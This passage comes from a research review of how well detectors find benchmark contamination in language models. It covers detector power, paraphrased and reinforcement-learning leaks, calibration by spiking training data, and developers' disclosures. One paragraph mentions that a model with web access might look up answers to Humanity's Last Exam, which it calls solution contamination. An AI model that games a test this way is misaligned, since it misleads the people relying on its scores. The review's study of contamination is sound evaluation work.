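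The formula failed in all nine cases. The actual power was between 1% and 74%, and where Shihab and colleagues could estimate how many texts were needed, the formula had prescribed only 54% to 86% of that number. In a related run, the formula still made large errors with e measured on the audit data itself, so the measured values of e weren't the main problem. A more likely cause is the normal approximation, which is poor for samples as small as the 14 to 72 texts the formula prescribed. The test Shihab and colleagues ran was also stricter than the formula assumes, and they didn't run the experiments that would separate these two causes.

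Simulating the test worked better than using the formula. Their planner repeatedly draws mock audits from the measured scores, runs the real test on each, and increases the number of texts until the test detects the leak often enough. It then checks that number on data it hasn't used. The planner recommended a number in eight of the nine cases, and the resulting power was between 78.5% and 92%. Six of these cases reached the 80% target, and the other two were too close to 80% for the trials to show whether they did. In the ninth case the planner recommended no number, whereas the formula had recommended 22 texts, which gave a power of 1%.

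The nine models had at most 410 million parameters, and the signals were strong, with e between about 1.7 and 3.5. Weaker signals require larger samples, where the normal approximation should be better. In a separate experiment with inserted SQuAD questions, the formula's numbers were still too low, but within a factor of two. The table of smallest detectable leaks is therefore probably a little optimistic, but good enough to show when a test has no realistic chance of finding a leak.

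## Do the measured error rates carry over to other models?

Most of the known error rates come from small models trained on exact copies of benchmark questions during pretraining. Commercial models are much larger. A real leak may involve a paraphrase or only part of a question, and it may happen early in pretraining or long after it ends. An auditor of a commercial model can therefore reasonably doubt that a false-negative rate measured on *Hubble* applies to it.

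Zarzecki and colleagues make a similar objection to whole-benchmark tests, because researchers have validated them almost entirely on models such as Pythia, which are trained in one stage on one large corpus. In their trials, LLM Dataset Inference did much worse on other models. On Pythia, it caught 12 of 16 exposed sets and flagged none of the 16 clean ones. On the other 21 models, it caught 11 of 32 exposed sets and wrongly flagged 14 of 80 clean ones. But the trials on those models also used different kinds of data, so the results don't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the data. Other experiments have changed fewer things at a time.

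### Paraphrases, shuffled words and bare answers

Shihab and colleagues compared four forms of leak in one small model, Pythia-160m. They continued its training for 400 steps on ordinary text mixed with four copies each of 200 SQuAD items, and held back another 200 items. In separate runs, they inserted the exact question and answer, a paraphrase, a version with the words shuffled, or the answer alone.

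They repeated this with five random seeds. For each seed they also trained a clean twin, which they call a clean continuation, from the same checkpoint on the same ordinary text in the same order, but without any SQuAD items. They then calculated

signal = (gap between exposed and held-back items in the contaminated model) − (the same gap in the clean twin).

Each gap is a difference in average loss, in units of the clean model's standard deviation. A positive signal means that exposure made the items more predictable. The last two columns below convert the signals into rough error rates, assuming normal curves of equal width.

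| Inserted text | Signal | Exposed items caught at 5% false positives | Smallest leak a test of 1,000 items can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 | 26% | 8% of items |
| Paraphrase | 0.70 | 17% | 11% |
| Shuffled words | 0.44 | 11% | 18% |
| Answer only | −0.01 | 5%, the same as chance | Not detectable |

By the same formulas, an auditor would need about twice as many items to detect a paraphrased leak as to detect an exact leak of the same size, and about five times as many if the words were shuffled.

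Without the clean twins, the answer-only leak would have seemed detectable. The contaminated model alone showed a gap of 0.19 between the two groups of items, and an earlier round with three seeds had given 0.15. But the clean twins showed about the same gap, although they had trained on neither group. Two groups of 200 items are rarely equally predictable, and further training on ordinary text can change the difference between them. Shihab and colleagues call this baseline drift. Subtracting the twins' gap from the contaminated model's left essentially nothing.

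The same problem appears in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), which tests for contamination by comparing a model's accuracy on original and paraphrased questions. The test flagged 62% to 86% of the deliberately contaminated models, depending on how they were contaminated. It flagged neither of the two models fine-tuned only on legitimate practice questions. These figures depend on subtracting the accuracy gap measured in a clean Llama 2 model. Without that step, the test would have falsely reported widespread contamination on HellaSwag. An auditor of a closed model usually has no clean version in which to measure this gap. Two clean models are also far too few to establish a low false-positive rate.

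The four signals in the SQuAD experiment do not give a fair comparison of the forms of contamination, because the amount of exposure differed. A small language model wrote the paraphrases, and Shihab and colleagues accepted one only if it kept the answer word for word, shared few enough words with the original, and had the same meaning according to two other models. Only 138 of the 200 items passed, so the paraphrase runs contained 552 insertions instead of 800, all from items that were easy to reword. The answer-only runs had 800 insertions but presumably far fewer tokens, since an answer is much shorter than a question.

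The four forms ranked in the same order with all five seeds, but with so few seeds, no difference between neighboring forms was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.094 for each). To isolate the effect of form, researchers would have to retrain every version on the same 138 items with equal numbers of copies and tokens.

Even within this one experiment, the false-positive rate varied from run to run. Shihab and colleagues used a test that should flag 5% of clean samples. It actually flagged between 0.1% and 8.4% across seeds in the exact-copy runs, and between 0% and 30.6% in the answer-only runs. Much of this variation may be chance, because each rate comes from a small pool of held-back items. It still means that a false-positive rate measured on one contaminated model can be misleading even for another model built the same way.

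A weaker signal does not imply a smaller effect on the score. In Singh's experiment with private facts, exposure still raised accuracy in all eight comparisons where the test tasks were reworded or restructured. Singh claims this only for controlled fine-tuning, not for leaks scattered across the web.

Some forms of leak remain almost unstudied. Angulo and colleagues describe "derivative" contamination, in which the model trained on a benchmark's source material but not on the benchmark. Braun has proposed measuring a separate detection floor for each form of leak, meaning the lowest duplicate count at which a detector works. Braun plans to train two small Pythia models on up to 32 copies but has not yet reported results.

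### Leaks during reinforcement learning

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning directly raise the probability of the training text. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model's own successful attempts, sometimes by scoring only the final answer, with 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Perplexity may therefore reveal little about which problems the model trained on.

Tao, Wang and colleagues built the RL-MIA test to check this in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2025). They took the 30 problems from each of the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, mixed half of them into about 46,000 other mathematics problems, and used the mixture for reinforcement learning. They also ran versions with two kinds of computer-generated logic puzzle, which the models are very unlikely to have trained on before. Because reinforcement learning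 changes a model's answers more than its predictions of the question, they applied the older detectors to the answers.

The table gives AUROCs for two 7-billion-parameter models. The averages also include the logic puzzles. ReCaLL measures how a text's probability changes when an unrelated clean passage is placed before it, and CDD measures how similar a model's repeated answers to the same prompt are.

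| Detector | Qwen2.5, AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5, AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5, average | DeepSeek-Math, AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-Math, AIME 2025 | DeepSeek-Math, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Min-K% | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| ReCaLL | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
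| CDD | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Self-Critique | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Self-Critique is the detector that Tao and colleagues designed for this kind of leak. It relies on the tendency of reinforcement learning to narrow a model's behavior to one way of solving a rewarded problem. The auditor has the model solve the problem, then shows it that solution and requests a different one. For every token in both solutions, the auditor computes the entropy,

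H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over all possible next tokens v,

which is high when the model is uncertain what to write next. The score is the cosine similarity of the two entropy sequences, multiplied by the length of the shorter solution divided by that of the longer. A high score suggests that the model could not leave its original path, and so that it had trained on the problem.

The AIME results are very imprecise because each compares only 15 exposed problems with 15 clean ones. With groups that small, a detector that guesses at random would have an AUROC between about 0.29 and 0.71 in 95% of trials. The averages are more convincing, and Self-Critique scored at least 0.60 in every AIME and logic-puzzle test, across five models. Still, if its scores follow normal distributions, an AUROC of 0.70 means it catches only about 18% of exposed problems at a 5% false-positive rate.

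Earlier contamination can also make a later leak harder to detect. Tao and colleagues put half of the GSM8K test set into the reinforcement learning data of a small Qwen model that had probably already trained on some of it. Self-Critique's AUROC was only 0.59. On the tenth of the questions with the weakest signs of earlier exposure, it was 0.88, compared with 0.54 on a random tenth. This fits their explanation that the earlier exposure had made the two halves harder to tell apart. However, they estimated earlier exposure from perplexity, which is a poor measure of it, and nobody outside Qwen's developer knows which questions the model had already trained on.

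*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak et al., 2026) looks for traces inside the model instead. The method blanks out key information in a problem and measures how far and in which direction the model's internal activations move, compared with their movement for similar problems. It also measures how much the activations vary when the incomplete problem is reworded. Gwak and colleagues tested it on three released models whose reinforcement learning data is public, using 30 problems from each model's data and, as the clean group, 30 from AIME 2026.

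| Detector | Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | LIMR | Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Self-Critique | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| LaRA | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

These AUROCs are hard to interpret because the two groups of problems came from different sources. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model Eurus was built on, solved 8 of the 30 exposed problems within five attempts but only 1 of the 30 clean ones. It had not yet had the reinforcement learning that exposed Eurus to those problems, so they were either easier than the clean ones or already familiar.

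Gwak and colleagues therefore ran a second test with the logic puzzles from RL-MIA, where exposed and clean items come from the same source. LaRA's AUROC was 0.62 to 0.72 on Eurus and 0.78 to 0.82 on LIMR, so it seems to detect some exposure. Self-Critique scored 0.58 to 0.66 on Eurus but only 0.46 to 0.53 on LIMR. It had scored 0.66 and 0.67 on the same kinds of puzzle in the original Qwen experiment. An error rate may therefore not carry over even between models of similar size with the same kind of leak at the same stage of training.

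LaRA also requires the model's internal activations and some questions known to be clean, which rules it out for outside auditors of closed models.

Later training can also weaken the signals that detectors use, which may be why a distilled DeepSeek model recited far fewer MATH-500 problems than its parent.

### Larger models and larger corpora

Larger models memorize a text after fewer copies. The AUROCs of Min-K%++ on MMLU in *Hubble* suggest how large this effect is. Having eight times as many parameters helped the detector more than having four times as many copies. With 500 billion training tokens, the AUROC was 0.731 for the 8-billion-parameter model at 4 copies and 0.681 for the 1-billion-parameter model at 16. It was 0.943 for the larger model at 16 copies and 0.887 for the smaller one at 64.

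Commercial models also train on much more text, which dilutes each copy. Llama 3's corpus is 30 times the size of Hubble's larger one, so a question would need 480 copies in it to be as frequent as one with 16 copies in Hubble's. The largest Llama 3 model has about 50 times as many parameters as the larger Hubble model. Two model sizes and two corpus sizes are too few to predict how either trend continues, so it is unclear whether the extra parameters outweigh the dilution.

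Experiments that scaled the model and corpus together don't settle the question either. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues found that four copies of a question raised scores more in larger models, even though those models trained on proportionally more text. Hayes and Shumailov also kept the ratio of text to parameters fixed, but the AUROC of their attack did not rise or fall steadily between 85 million and 1 billion parameters. The two results are compatible because the first experiment measured scores, while the second measured how well an attack detected text the model had seen once.

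For a frontier model, an outside auditor also doesn't know how many copies of the test data survived deduplication and filtering, when they appeared in training, or what the learning rate was at the time. A detector's power could therefore be higher or lower than it was on the deliberately contaminated models. The reinforcement learning experiments are little help here because their largest model had 8 billion parameters.

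### An optimistic bound on detection

Error rates from exact copies can still serve as an optimistic bound. A detector that misses most exact copies under favorable conditions will probably miss at least as many paraphrases under worse ones. For example, at a 5% false-positive rate, Min-K%++ caught roughly 9% of the MMLU questions that had one exact copy in the larger Hubble model's training data. It would be surprising if it caught a larger share of questions that had leaked into the same model as a single paraphrase.

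This argument requires several things to be true.

- The detector looks for traces of exact wording, and the auditor uses the same implementation as in the original test.
- The test model memorized the inserted text at least as strongly as the audited model would have memorized the suspected leak. This depends on model size, corpus size, number of copies, timing and learning rate.
- The auditor sets the threshold to give the same false-positive rate on suitable clean questions for the audited model.

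The bound applies only to power. There is no reason to expect one model's false-positive rate to be an upper or lower bound on another's. The exceptions are tests whose false-positive guarantee comes from a random draw, such as a shuffled question order or randomly chosen planted answers.

The second condition is the hardest to check for a closed model, and the bound can be badly wrong when that condition fails. Suppose an auditor tests Min-K%++ on the smaller Hubble model and finds an AUROC of 0.681 at 16 copies. If scores are normally distributed, the detector would catch about 16% of the exposed questions at a 5% false-positive rate. With the same questions and number of copies, it would catch about 72% on the larger model, so an auditor who treated 16% as the upper limit would wrongly dismiss a useful detector.

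The bound can also fail when a detector tests for knowledge of a text's content instead of its wording. The Hubble team trained one 8-billion-parameter model on exact copies of invented biographies and another on paraphrases, then tested whether each could supply personal details given only a name. At high duplicate counts, the model trained on paraphrases was more accurate. A detector that asks about the content of benchmark questions might therefore detect paraphrased leaks more easily than exact copies.

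## How do inserted test items calibrate a detector?

A developer can insert a few test items into the training data of the model it plans to release and hold back similar ones. Running a detector on both sets shows how it behaves on that exact model, so the developer doesn't have to rely on error rates from another model. The developer can then calibrate the detector, either by choosing a threshold that flags a given share of clean items, such as 5%, or by converting each score into a probability that the item was in the training data.

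### Setting a threshold

An auditor scores items known to be clean and sets the threshold at a high percentile of those scores, as *Stolen Memories* (2019) recommends for attacks on classifiers. With 199 clean items, the auditor could flag anything that scores above the tenth-highest clean score. A new clean item from the same distribution then has a 10 in 200 chance, or 5%, of being falsely flagged.

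That 5% is an average over all the sets of 199 items the auditor might have drawn. For any particular set, the true false-positive rate will usually be between about 2% and 8%. With only 19 clean items and the highest score as the threshold, the average is still 5%, but there is a 14% chance that the true rate is above 10%.

To set a detector's threshold on the model under audit, an auditor needs labels showing which items that model was trained on. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) calls thresholds set on the target model "optimistic", because an outside attacker lacks these labels and would have to use stand-in models. A developer that inserts its own test items has the labels, so it can set the threshold on the target model directly.

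Even with the right threshold, the share of flags that are wrong depends on the base rate. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the expected share below a chosen limit by using p-values based on clean items to select which items to flag. *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (2026) points out that running this procedure separately on each model removes different questions for each, so the models are no longer compared on the same questions.

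Deleting the flagged items also leaves some exposed ones behind, a problem that *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) analyzes with a counting argument. If a share α of the benchmark is exposed, the exposed share of what remains is

(α × false-negative rate) / (α × false-negative rate + (1 − α) × (1 − false-positive rate)).

Suppose 30% of a benchmark leaked, and an auditor removes the items that Min-K%++ flags on the larger Hubble model at a 5% false-positive rate. If each leaked item appeared 16 times in the training data, the detector would miss roughly 28% of them, and about 11% of the remaining items would be leaked. If each appeared once, it would miss about 91%, and the leaked share would fall only from 30% to 29%.

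### Turning a score into a probability

A probability is more informative than a flag, because it distinguishes an item just above the threshold from one far above it. The usual way to get one is Platt scaling, which John Platt developed for an older kind of classifier. It passes the score s through an S-shaped logistic curve with two parameters:

p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b))).

The parameter a determines how steep the curve is, and a and b together determine where it crosses 50%. Fitting the curve means finding the values of a and b that make the known labels most probable.

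As an invented example, suppose a developer has eight labeled items and a detector whose higher scores suggest exposure. The four clean items score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the four exposed items score 3, 4, 5 and 6. The best fit is a = 1.55 and b = −5.43, which gives these probabilities:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known labels | Clean | Clean | One of each | One of each | Exposed | Exposed |
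| Probability of exposure | 2% | 9% | 32% | 68% | 91% | 98% |

Eight items are weak evidence for a probability of 98%. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a common remedy: replacing the labels 1 and 0 with less extreme targets. For N₊ exposed and N₋ clean items, the targets are (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and 1/(N₋ + 2), or 5/6 and 1/6 here. Refitting with these targets lowers the slope to about 0.70 and the probability at a score of 6 to 85%.

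Platt scaling is exactly right when clean and exposed scores follow normal curves of equal width, as *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications* (2024) shows. If the curves have means μ₀ and μ₁ and standard deviation σ, and a share π of the items is exposed, then

a = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ² and b = (μ₀² − μ₁²) / (2σ²) + log(π / (1 − π)).

The base rate π appears only in b. In the example, half of the items were exposed, and a score of 5 gave odds of about 10 to 1 that an item was exposed, or a probability of 91%. In a benchmark with only a tenth of its items exposed, the same score would give one-ninth the odds, or a probability of 53%. A developer who inserts equal numbers of exposed and clean items therefore has to adjust b before using the curve on a real benchmark, and the right adjustment depends on that benchmark's base rate, which nobody knows exactly.

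Scores often don't follow such neat curves. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, warns that Platt scaling's fixed S-shape can produce overconfident probabilities, and shows a case where the method made them worse over part of the range. Platt scaling also can't improve a weak detector, because it never changes the order of the items. For questions with one copy in the training data, the fitted curve would be almost flat, so every question would get a probability close to the base rate.

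### Spiking the training data

Wei and colleagues proposed that developers calibrate detectors by "spiking" their training data, which means inserting some test items at known rates and holding others back. Privacy researchers had already used a similar design. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), a coin flip decides whether each of many examples, called canaries, goes into the training data. The auditor guesses from the model's scores which canaries were included. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) recommends planting canaries in the run that produces the final model, so that the audit applies to the model people will use and needs no second run.

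Wei and colleagues use the calibrated detector both to find exposed items and to correct the benchmark score. For each item i, let yᵢ be 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not. Let cᵢ be the estimated probability that the item was exposed, and qᵢ the estimated probability that the model would have answered correctly without exposure. They compare four estimates of the clean score on n items.

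- Naive: (1/n) Σ yᵢ. This is the ordinary score, with no correction.
- Inverse propensity weighting: Σ (1 − cᵢ) yᵢ / Σ (1 − cᵢ). Items count for less the more likely they are to be exposed, so this is a gradual form of dropping them.
- Imputation: (1/n) Σ qᵢ. This ignores the model's answers and averages the predictions.
- Combined: (1/n) Σ [cᵢ qᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) yᵢ]. This relies on the model's answer for items that look clean and on the prediction for items that look exposed.

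Take an invented five-item test on which items A and B leaked. Both are hard, and the clean twin gets them wrong.

| Item | Model's answer (y) | Probability of exposure (c) | Predicted clean accuracy (q) | Clean twin's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 |

The estimates should recover the clean twin's score, which is 2 out of 5, or 40%. The naive estimate is 4 out of 5, or 80%. Inverse propensity weighting uses weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, which add up to 3.0. The weights of the correct answers add up to 2.1, so the estimate is 70%. Imputation averages the q column and gives 46%. In the combined estimate, item A contributes 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28, and the others contribute 0.36, 0.98, 0.04 and 0.97. The total is 2.63 out of 5, or 53%.

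### The simulation on Hubble

Wei and colleagues tested the estimators on the Hubble models with 8 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. They set aside half of the test items at each duplicate count, about 4,000 in all, to serve as the spiked items. From the other half they drew 1,000 mock test sets for each condition. Each set had 500 items, 30% of them exposed, and the value to estimate was the clean twin's accuracy on the same 500 items.

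Platt scaling converted Min-K%++ scores into exposure probabilities. A second Platt curve, fitted only on clean items, converted another model's (Qwen3 8B's) confidence in each correct answer into a predicted accuracy.

These are the errors on MMLU, in percentage points. They are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses.

| Estimator | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies |
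|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| Imputation | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The combined estimate removes most of the error at 16 or more copies. At one copy, it does slightly worse than no correction, but there is little inflation to remove.

The method is less successful on PopQA. At high exposure, the naive estimate was off by 24.0 points, inverse propensity weighting by 18.2 and the combined estimate by 9.1. Min-K%++ separated exposed from clean items almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995, but its scores were probably poorly calibrated as probabilities. The calibration set included items with only one copy, which score much like clean ones and so flatten the Platt curve. Calculating roughly from the errors, each heavily exposed item kept about 70% of the weight of a clean one.

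Imputation, which doesn't use the detector at all, was off by only 1.4 points on PopQA.

The team also tried a correction that needs no spiked items, adapted from the rule in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* that picks the threshold with the most significant score gain. On HellaSwag, this correction was off by 7.8 to 10.0 points, and at every level of exposure it did worse than no correction. Across the benchmarks, it typically marked about 60% of items as contaminated, twice the true share.

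The simulation favored all the estimators by using the twin's answers for clean items instead of the contaminated model's own. Wei and colleagues did this to keep random differences between the two training runs out of the comparison, but it also removed any spillover, meaning any effect of the exposed items on the model's answers to the clean ones. They regard spillover as a form of generalization that needs no correction.

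### When the hard items leak

In those trials, exposure had nothing to do with difficulty. Wei and colleagues also ran trials in which all the exposed items were easy, medium or hard for the clean twin, with 64 or 256 copies of each. The errors on MMLU were:

| Estimator | Easy items exposed | Medium items exposed | Hard items exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.5 | 10.3 | 29.2 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 7.5 | 4.1 | 22.3 |
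| Imputation | 15.5 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 11.2 | 2.0 | 15.4 |

With hard items, the naive error is close to its maximum of 30 points, so the model must have gone from answering wrong to answering right on nearly every exposed item.

Dropping the suspected items fails here even if the detector makes no mistakes. Suppose the clean twin gets half of the 350 clean items right and none of the 150 exposed items, which are harder. Its score is 175 out of 500, or 35%. Once the auditor removes the exposed items, the score rises to 175 out of 350, or 50%, which is 15 points too high because the remaining test is easier than the original. To recover the right score, the auditor has to estimate how the model would have done on the removed items. Imputation does this and has the smallest error, but is still off by 10.5 points.

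Correction makes the score on easy items less accurate. The model would have answered them correctly anyway, so the naive score is already nearly right. The prediction based on Qwen3 8B was off by less than one point on average over all of MMLU, but by about 16 points on easy items and 15 on hard ones. It presumably overestimated the difficulty of easy items and underestimated that of hard ones.

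A developer doesn't know in advance which kind of item leaked. Comparing the predicted difficulty of items that have high exposure probabilities with that of items that have low ones would give some indication, at least when exposure was heavy enough for the detector to work.

### How many items, and from where?

Platt scaling has only two parameters, so it needs little data. At high exposure, inverse propensity weighting worked about as well with ten spiked items, spread over the duplicate counts, as with thousands. The abstract of a later version, *Spiking the training data to adjust for test set contamination*, says more cautiously that ten are "typically" enough. Imputation caught up only when several hundred items were available for predicting clean accuracy.

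Ten items are enough to fit a curve but not to set a strict threshold. If five are clean, the lowest false-positive rate the developer can guarantee by ranking their scores is 1 in 6.

A developer with many spare items may not need the correction, because it could test the model on those items instead. Wei and colleagues include this option as a baseline. For a model that gets half its answers right, about 70 fresh questions would give an error of around 6.4 points, the same as inverse propensity weighting on heavily exposed MMLU items. Ten would give an error of about 16 points, so spiking is most useful when fresh questions are scarce.

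The spiked items also don't have to come from the benchmark under suspicion. This matters because someone may publish a new benchmark or discover a leak in an old one after training, when the developer can no longer add spiked items. The Hubble models were trained on inserted Wikipedia passages, so Wei and colleagues could calibrate Min-K% on those passages and apply it to five benchmarks. Each cell below gives the naive error, then the error of inverse propensity weighting with the Wikipedia calibration.

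| Exposure | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 copy | 1.1 → 1.7 | 0.9 → 5.7 | 1.8 → 3.6 | 0.9 → 4.4 | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| 16 copies | 3.0 → 1.3 | 5.1 → 3.5 | 6.4 → 6.9 | 3.0 → 3.5 | 11.6 → 3.9 |
| 64 or 256 copies | 4.6 → 1.4 | 5.8 → 5.4 | 13.1 → 5.5 | 5.3 → 3.9 | 24.0 → 5.8 |

The Wikipedia calibration helped on every benchmark at high exposure, on three of five at 16 copies and on none at one copy. With Min-K%++, the calibrated errors were identical to the naive ones at every exposure level, which suggests that the curve gave all the benchmark items nearly the same probability. Wei and colleagues attribute the poorer transfer of Min-K%++ to how it normalizes scores.

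### Will developers cooperate?

Only the developer can insert test items into a model's training data, and only before or during training, so the method cannot be used on closed models that already exist. Bordt and Pawelczyk note that few open training runs include such insertions, and they suspect that developers fear damaging the model. The ten experiments they inserted barely changed their own model's general accuracy.

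*Apertus* (2025) describes a similar experiment at a much larger scale. Apertus is a Swiss family of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. To study memorization, its developers inserted passages from Project Gutenberg books into the training data between 1 and 128 times. The insertions came to about 2.4 billion tokens, or 0.016% of the data. Because they were book passages rather than test items, they show that a developer will plant canaries, but not that one will plant benchmark questions.

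To test the canaries, the developers gave the 70-billion-parameter model 500 tokens of a passage and compared its continuation with the real one. The average ROUGE-L was 0.178 for passages it had never trained on and 0.188 for those with 128 copies in its training data. A completion check would therefore miss nearly all of the repeated passages, and an outside auditor couldn't have known this. The developers attribute the low scores to Goldfish Loss, a training method that skips some tokens when computing the loss so that the model can't learn a passage word for word. They did not report whether perplexity would still reveal the exposure.

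The models closely reproduced 22 of the 10,672 inserted passages. All 22 came from famous works, such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, that also appeared many times elsewhere in the training data. The recorded duplicate counts for these passages were therefore too low, the kind of error *Hubble* tried to prevent by removing existing copies before inserting new ones.

Even a developer that cooperates could treat the spiked items differently from ordinary data, deliberately or not. If it inserts them late in training, the model will memorize them unusually well. Calibrating on them will then set the expected score for exposed items too high, and real leaks from earlier in training will look clean. Spiked items inserted after deduplication also keep all their copies, while deduplication may remove most copies of a real leak.

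Anyone who prepares the data might also recognize the inserted items and filter them out. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) tested whether canaries in DNA data could be distinguished from ordinary sequences. Only length distinguished them, but it did so perfectly, since the canaries had 64 letters and the training sequences 256. Benchmark questions are even easier to find, because anyone with a copy of the benchmark can search for them.

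### Leaks unlike the spiked items

Spiking uses up test items, since a question the developer put in the training data can no longer measure ability. Ten questions are a small loss for a large benchmark but a third of a 30-problem AIME competition. The held-back items must also be clean. If some had already leaked, the clean scores would be too high, and the developer would set the threshold too high and miss more real leaks.

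More seriously, the simulation covers only exact copies, a limitation Wei and colleagues acknowledge. If a paraphrased leak raised the score but left a weaker trace, the item would get too low a probability of exposure, and the combined estimate would correct little of the inflation.

Fine-tuning results suggest that this risk is real. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) trained four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 100 GSM8K questions each. Compared with unexposed questions, accuracy rose by 25 points on the exact wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never trained on. If knowledge can pass from the original to a paraphrase, it can probably pass the other way, though these were small models with a concentrated leak.

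They also found signs of the spillover that the Hubble simulation leaves out. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model on half of a set of 120 arithmetic questions. The model's advantage on the published wording over reworded versions grew by 2 points across the whole set, and was no larger on the exposed half. When this happens, even items that a detector correctly identifies as clean have inflated scores, and reweighting can't remove the inflation.

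The format of the inserted items can also determine whether they raise the test score. When Opoku and Banahene first tried to leak ARC questions into a model, each training example ended with the letter of the correct option, but their test compared the probabilities of the options' full text. Accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points. After they replaced the letter with the text of the answer, exposure raised accuracy by 49 points relative to unexposed questions. The training loss had fallen normally in the failed attempt, so a developer should check that inserted items raise the score before using them for calibration.

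## How should evaluations report detector error rates?

A contamination result is hard to interpret unless the evaluation also reports how often the detector flags clean questions, how large a leak must be for the detector to find it, and how many tests the auditor ran. Developers now describe several kinds of contamination check when they release a model, but describing a check doesn't show how often it is wrong.

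### What developers report now

In *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* (2024), Zhang, Klyman and colleagues surveyed 30 developers. Only nine gave the public a way to judge how much of a test set was in the training data. Four released the training data, and five published overlap statistics along with their method. The paper argues that every developer should do one or the other when reporting a score on a public test set.

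Some recent disclosures acknowledge a risk of contamination but don't estimate its size, which makes them hard to use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 91.33% on 49 mathematics problems drawn from research abstracts posted in June 2026. The models' training data runs up to the same month. Anthropic notes that some of the abstracts may be in that data, that it has not checked, and that it can't rule out contamination.

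A model with web access might look up the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this problem "solution contamination". Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had another model review every transcript, and marked answers wrong in confirmed cases. The section describing these steps doesn't estimate how many cases the reviewing model misses. An error rate for transcript review wouldn't measure how well a detector finds contamination in training data.

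For an earlier *System Card* (2026), Anthropic checked Claude Mythos Preview's coding results for memorization. According to an online summary, a Claude-based auditor compares each of the model's patches with the official solution and estimates the probability that the model memorized that solution. The auditor discounts overlap that any competent programmer would produce. A companion page, *Section 6*, reports that the model's gains on SWE-bench persisted at every threshold for discarding suspicious patches.

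That is useful evidence that the result doesn't depend on one choice of threshold. It is weaker evidence that memorization played no part, because a patch the model memorized and then rewrote could get a low probability at any threshold. To find out how often this happens, someone would have to run the auditor on patches from a model deliberately trained on some of the solutions.

Developers can also drop a benchmark they suspect is contaminated. Anthropic left MMMU-Pro, a test with images, out of the Mythos Preview results because it couldn't resolve its concerns about contamination. When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, it recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro, which the Fable 5.1 card uses. After switching, developers don't need detector error rates until the new benchmark leaks.

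Anand notes that the developers of Olmo 3 filtered benchmark matches out of the later stages of training but not out of pretraining. Because the data is public, Spiesberger and colleagues were able to show that such a filter misses more than nine in ten near-duplicates.

Official guidance is at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft, NIST AI 800-2, until March 31, 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary. A best-practice document from the international evaluation network NAAIMES (2026) explicitly excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

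Researchers often omit uncertainty from ordinary benchmark scores too. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### A minimum report

Eight entries would let a reader judge most contamination results.

- **Unit tested.** The auditor should state whether the test concerns single questions, the whole benchmark or score inflation, and how many independent questions it used. Shihab and colleagues count near-duplicates, and repeated answers to the same question, as one unit.
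- **Access.** A search of the training data, a probability score and a completion check can each miss leaks that another would find. The exact implementation matters as well, since two papers got quite different AUROCs for what was nominally the same detector.
- **Threshold, and how the auditor fixed it.** A threshold chosen after looking at the results will produce more false positives than its stated rate. Anand registered four hypotheses before running the main experiment and reported the one that failed, so readers can tell planned tests from later ones.
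- **False-positive rate on matched controls, with an interval.** The auditor should also report a blind baseline to show that the controls really match. Six of the comparisons by Shihab and colleagues failed this check because the exposed and clean texts came from different collections.
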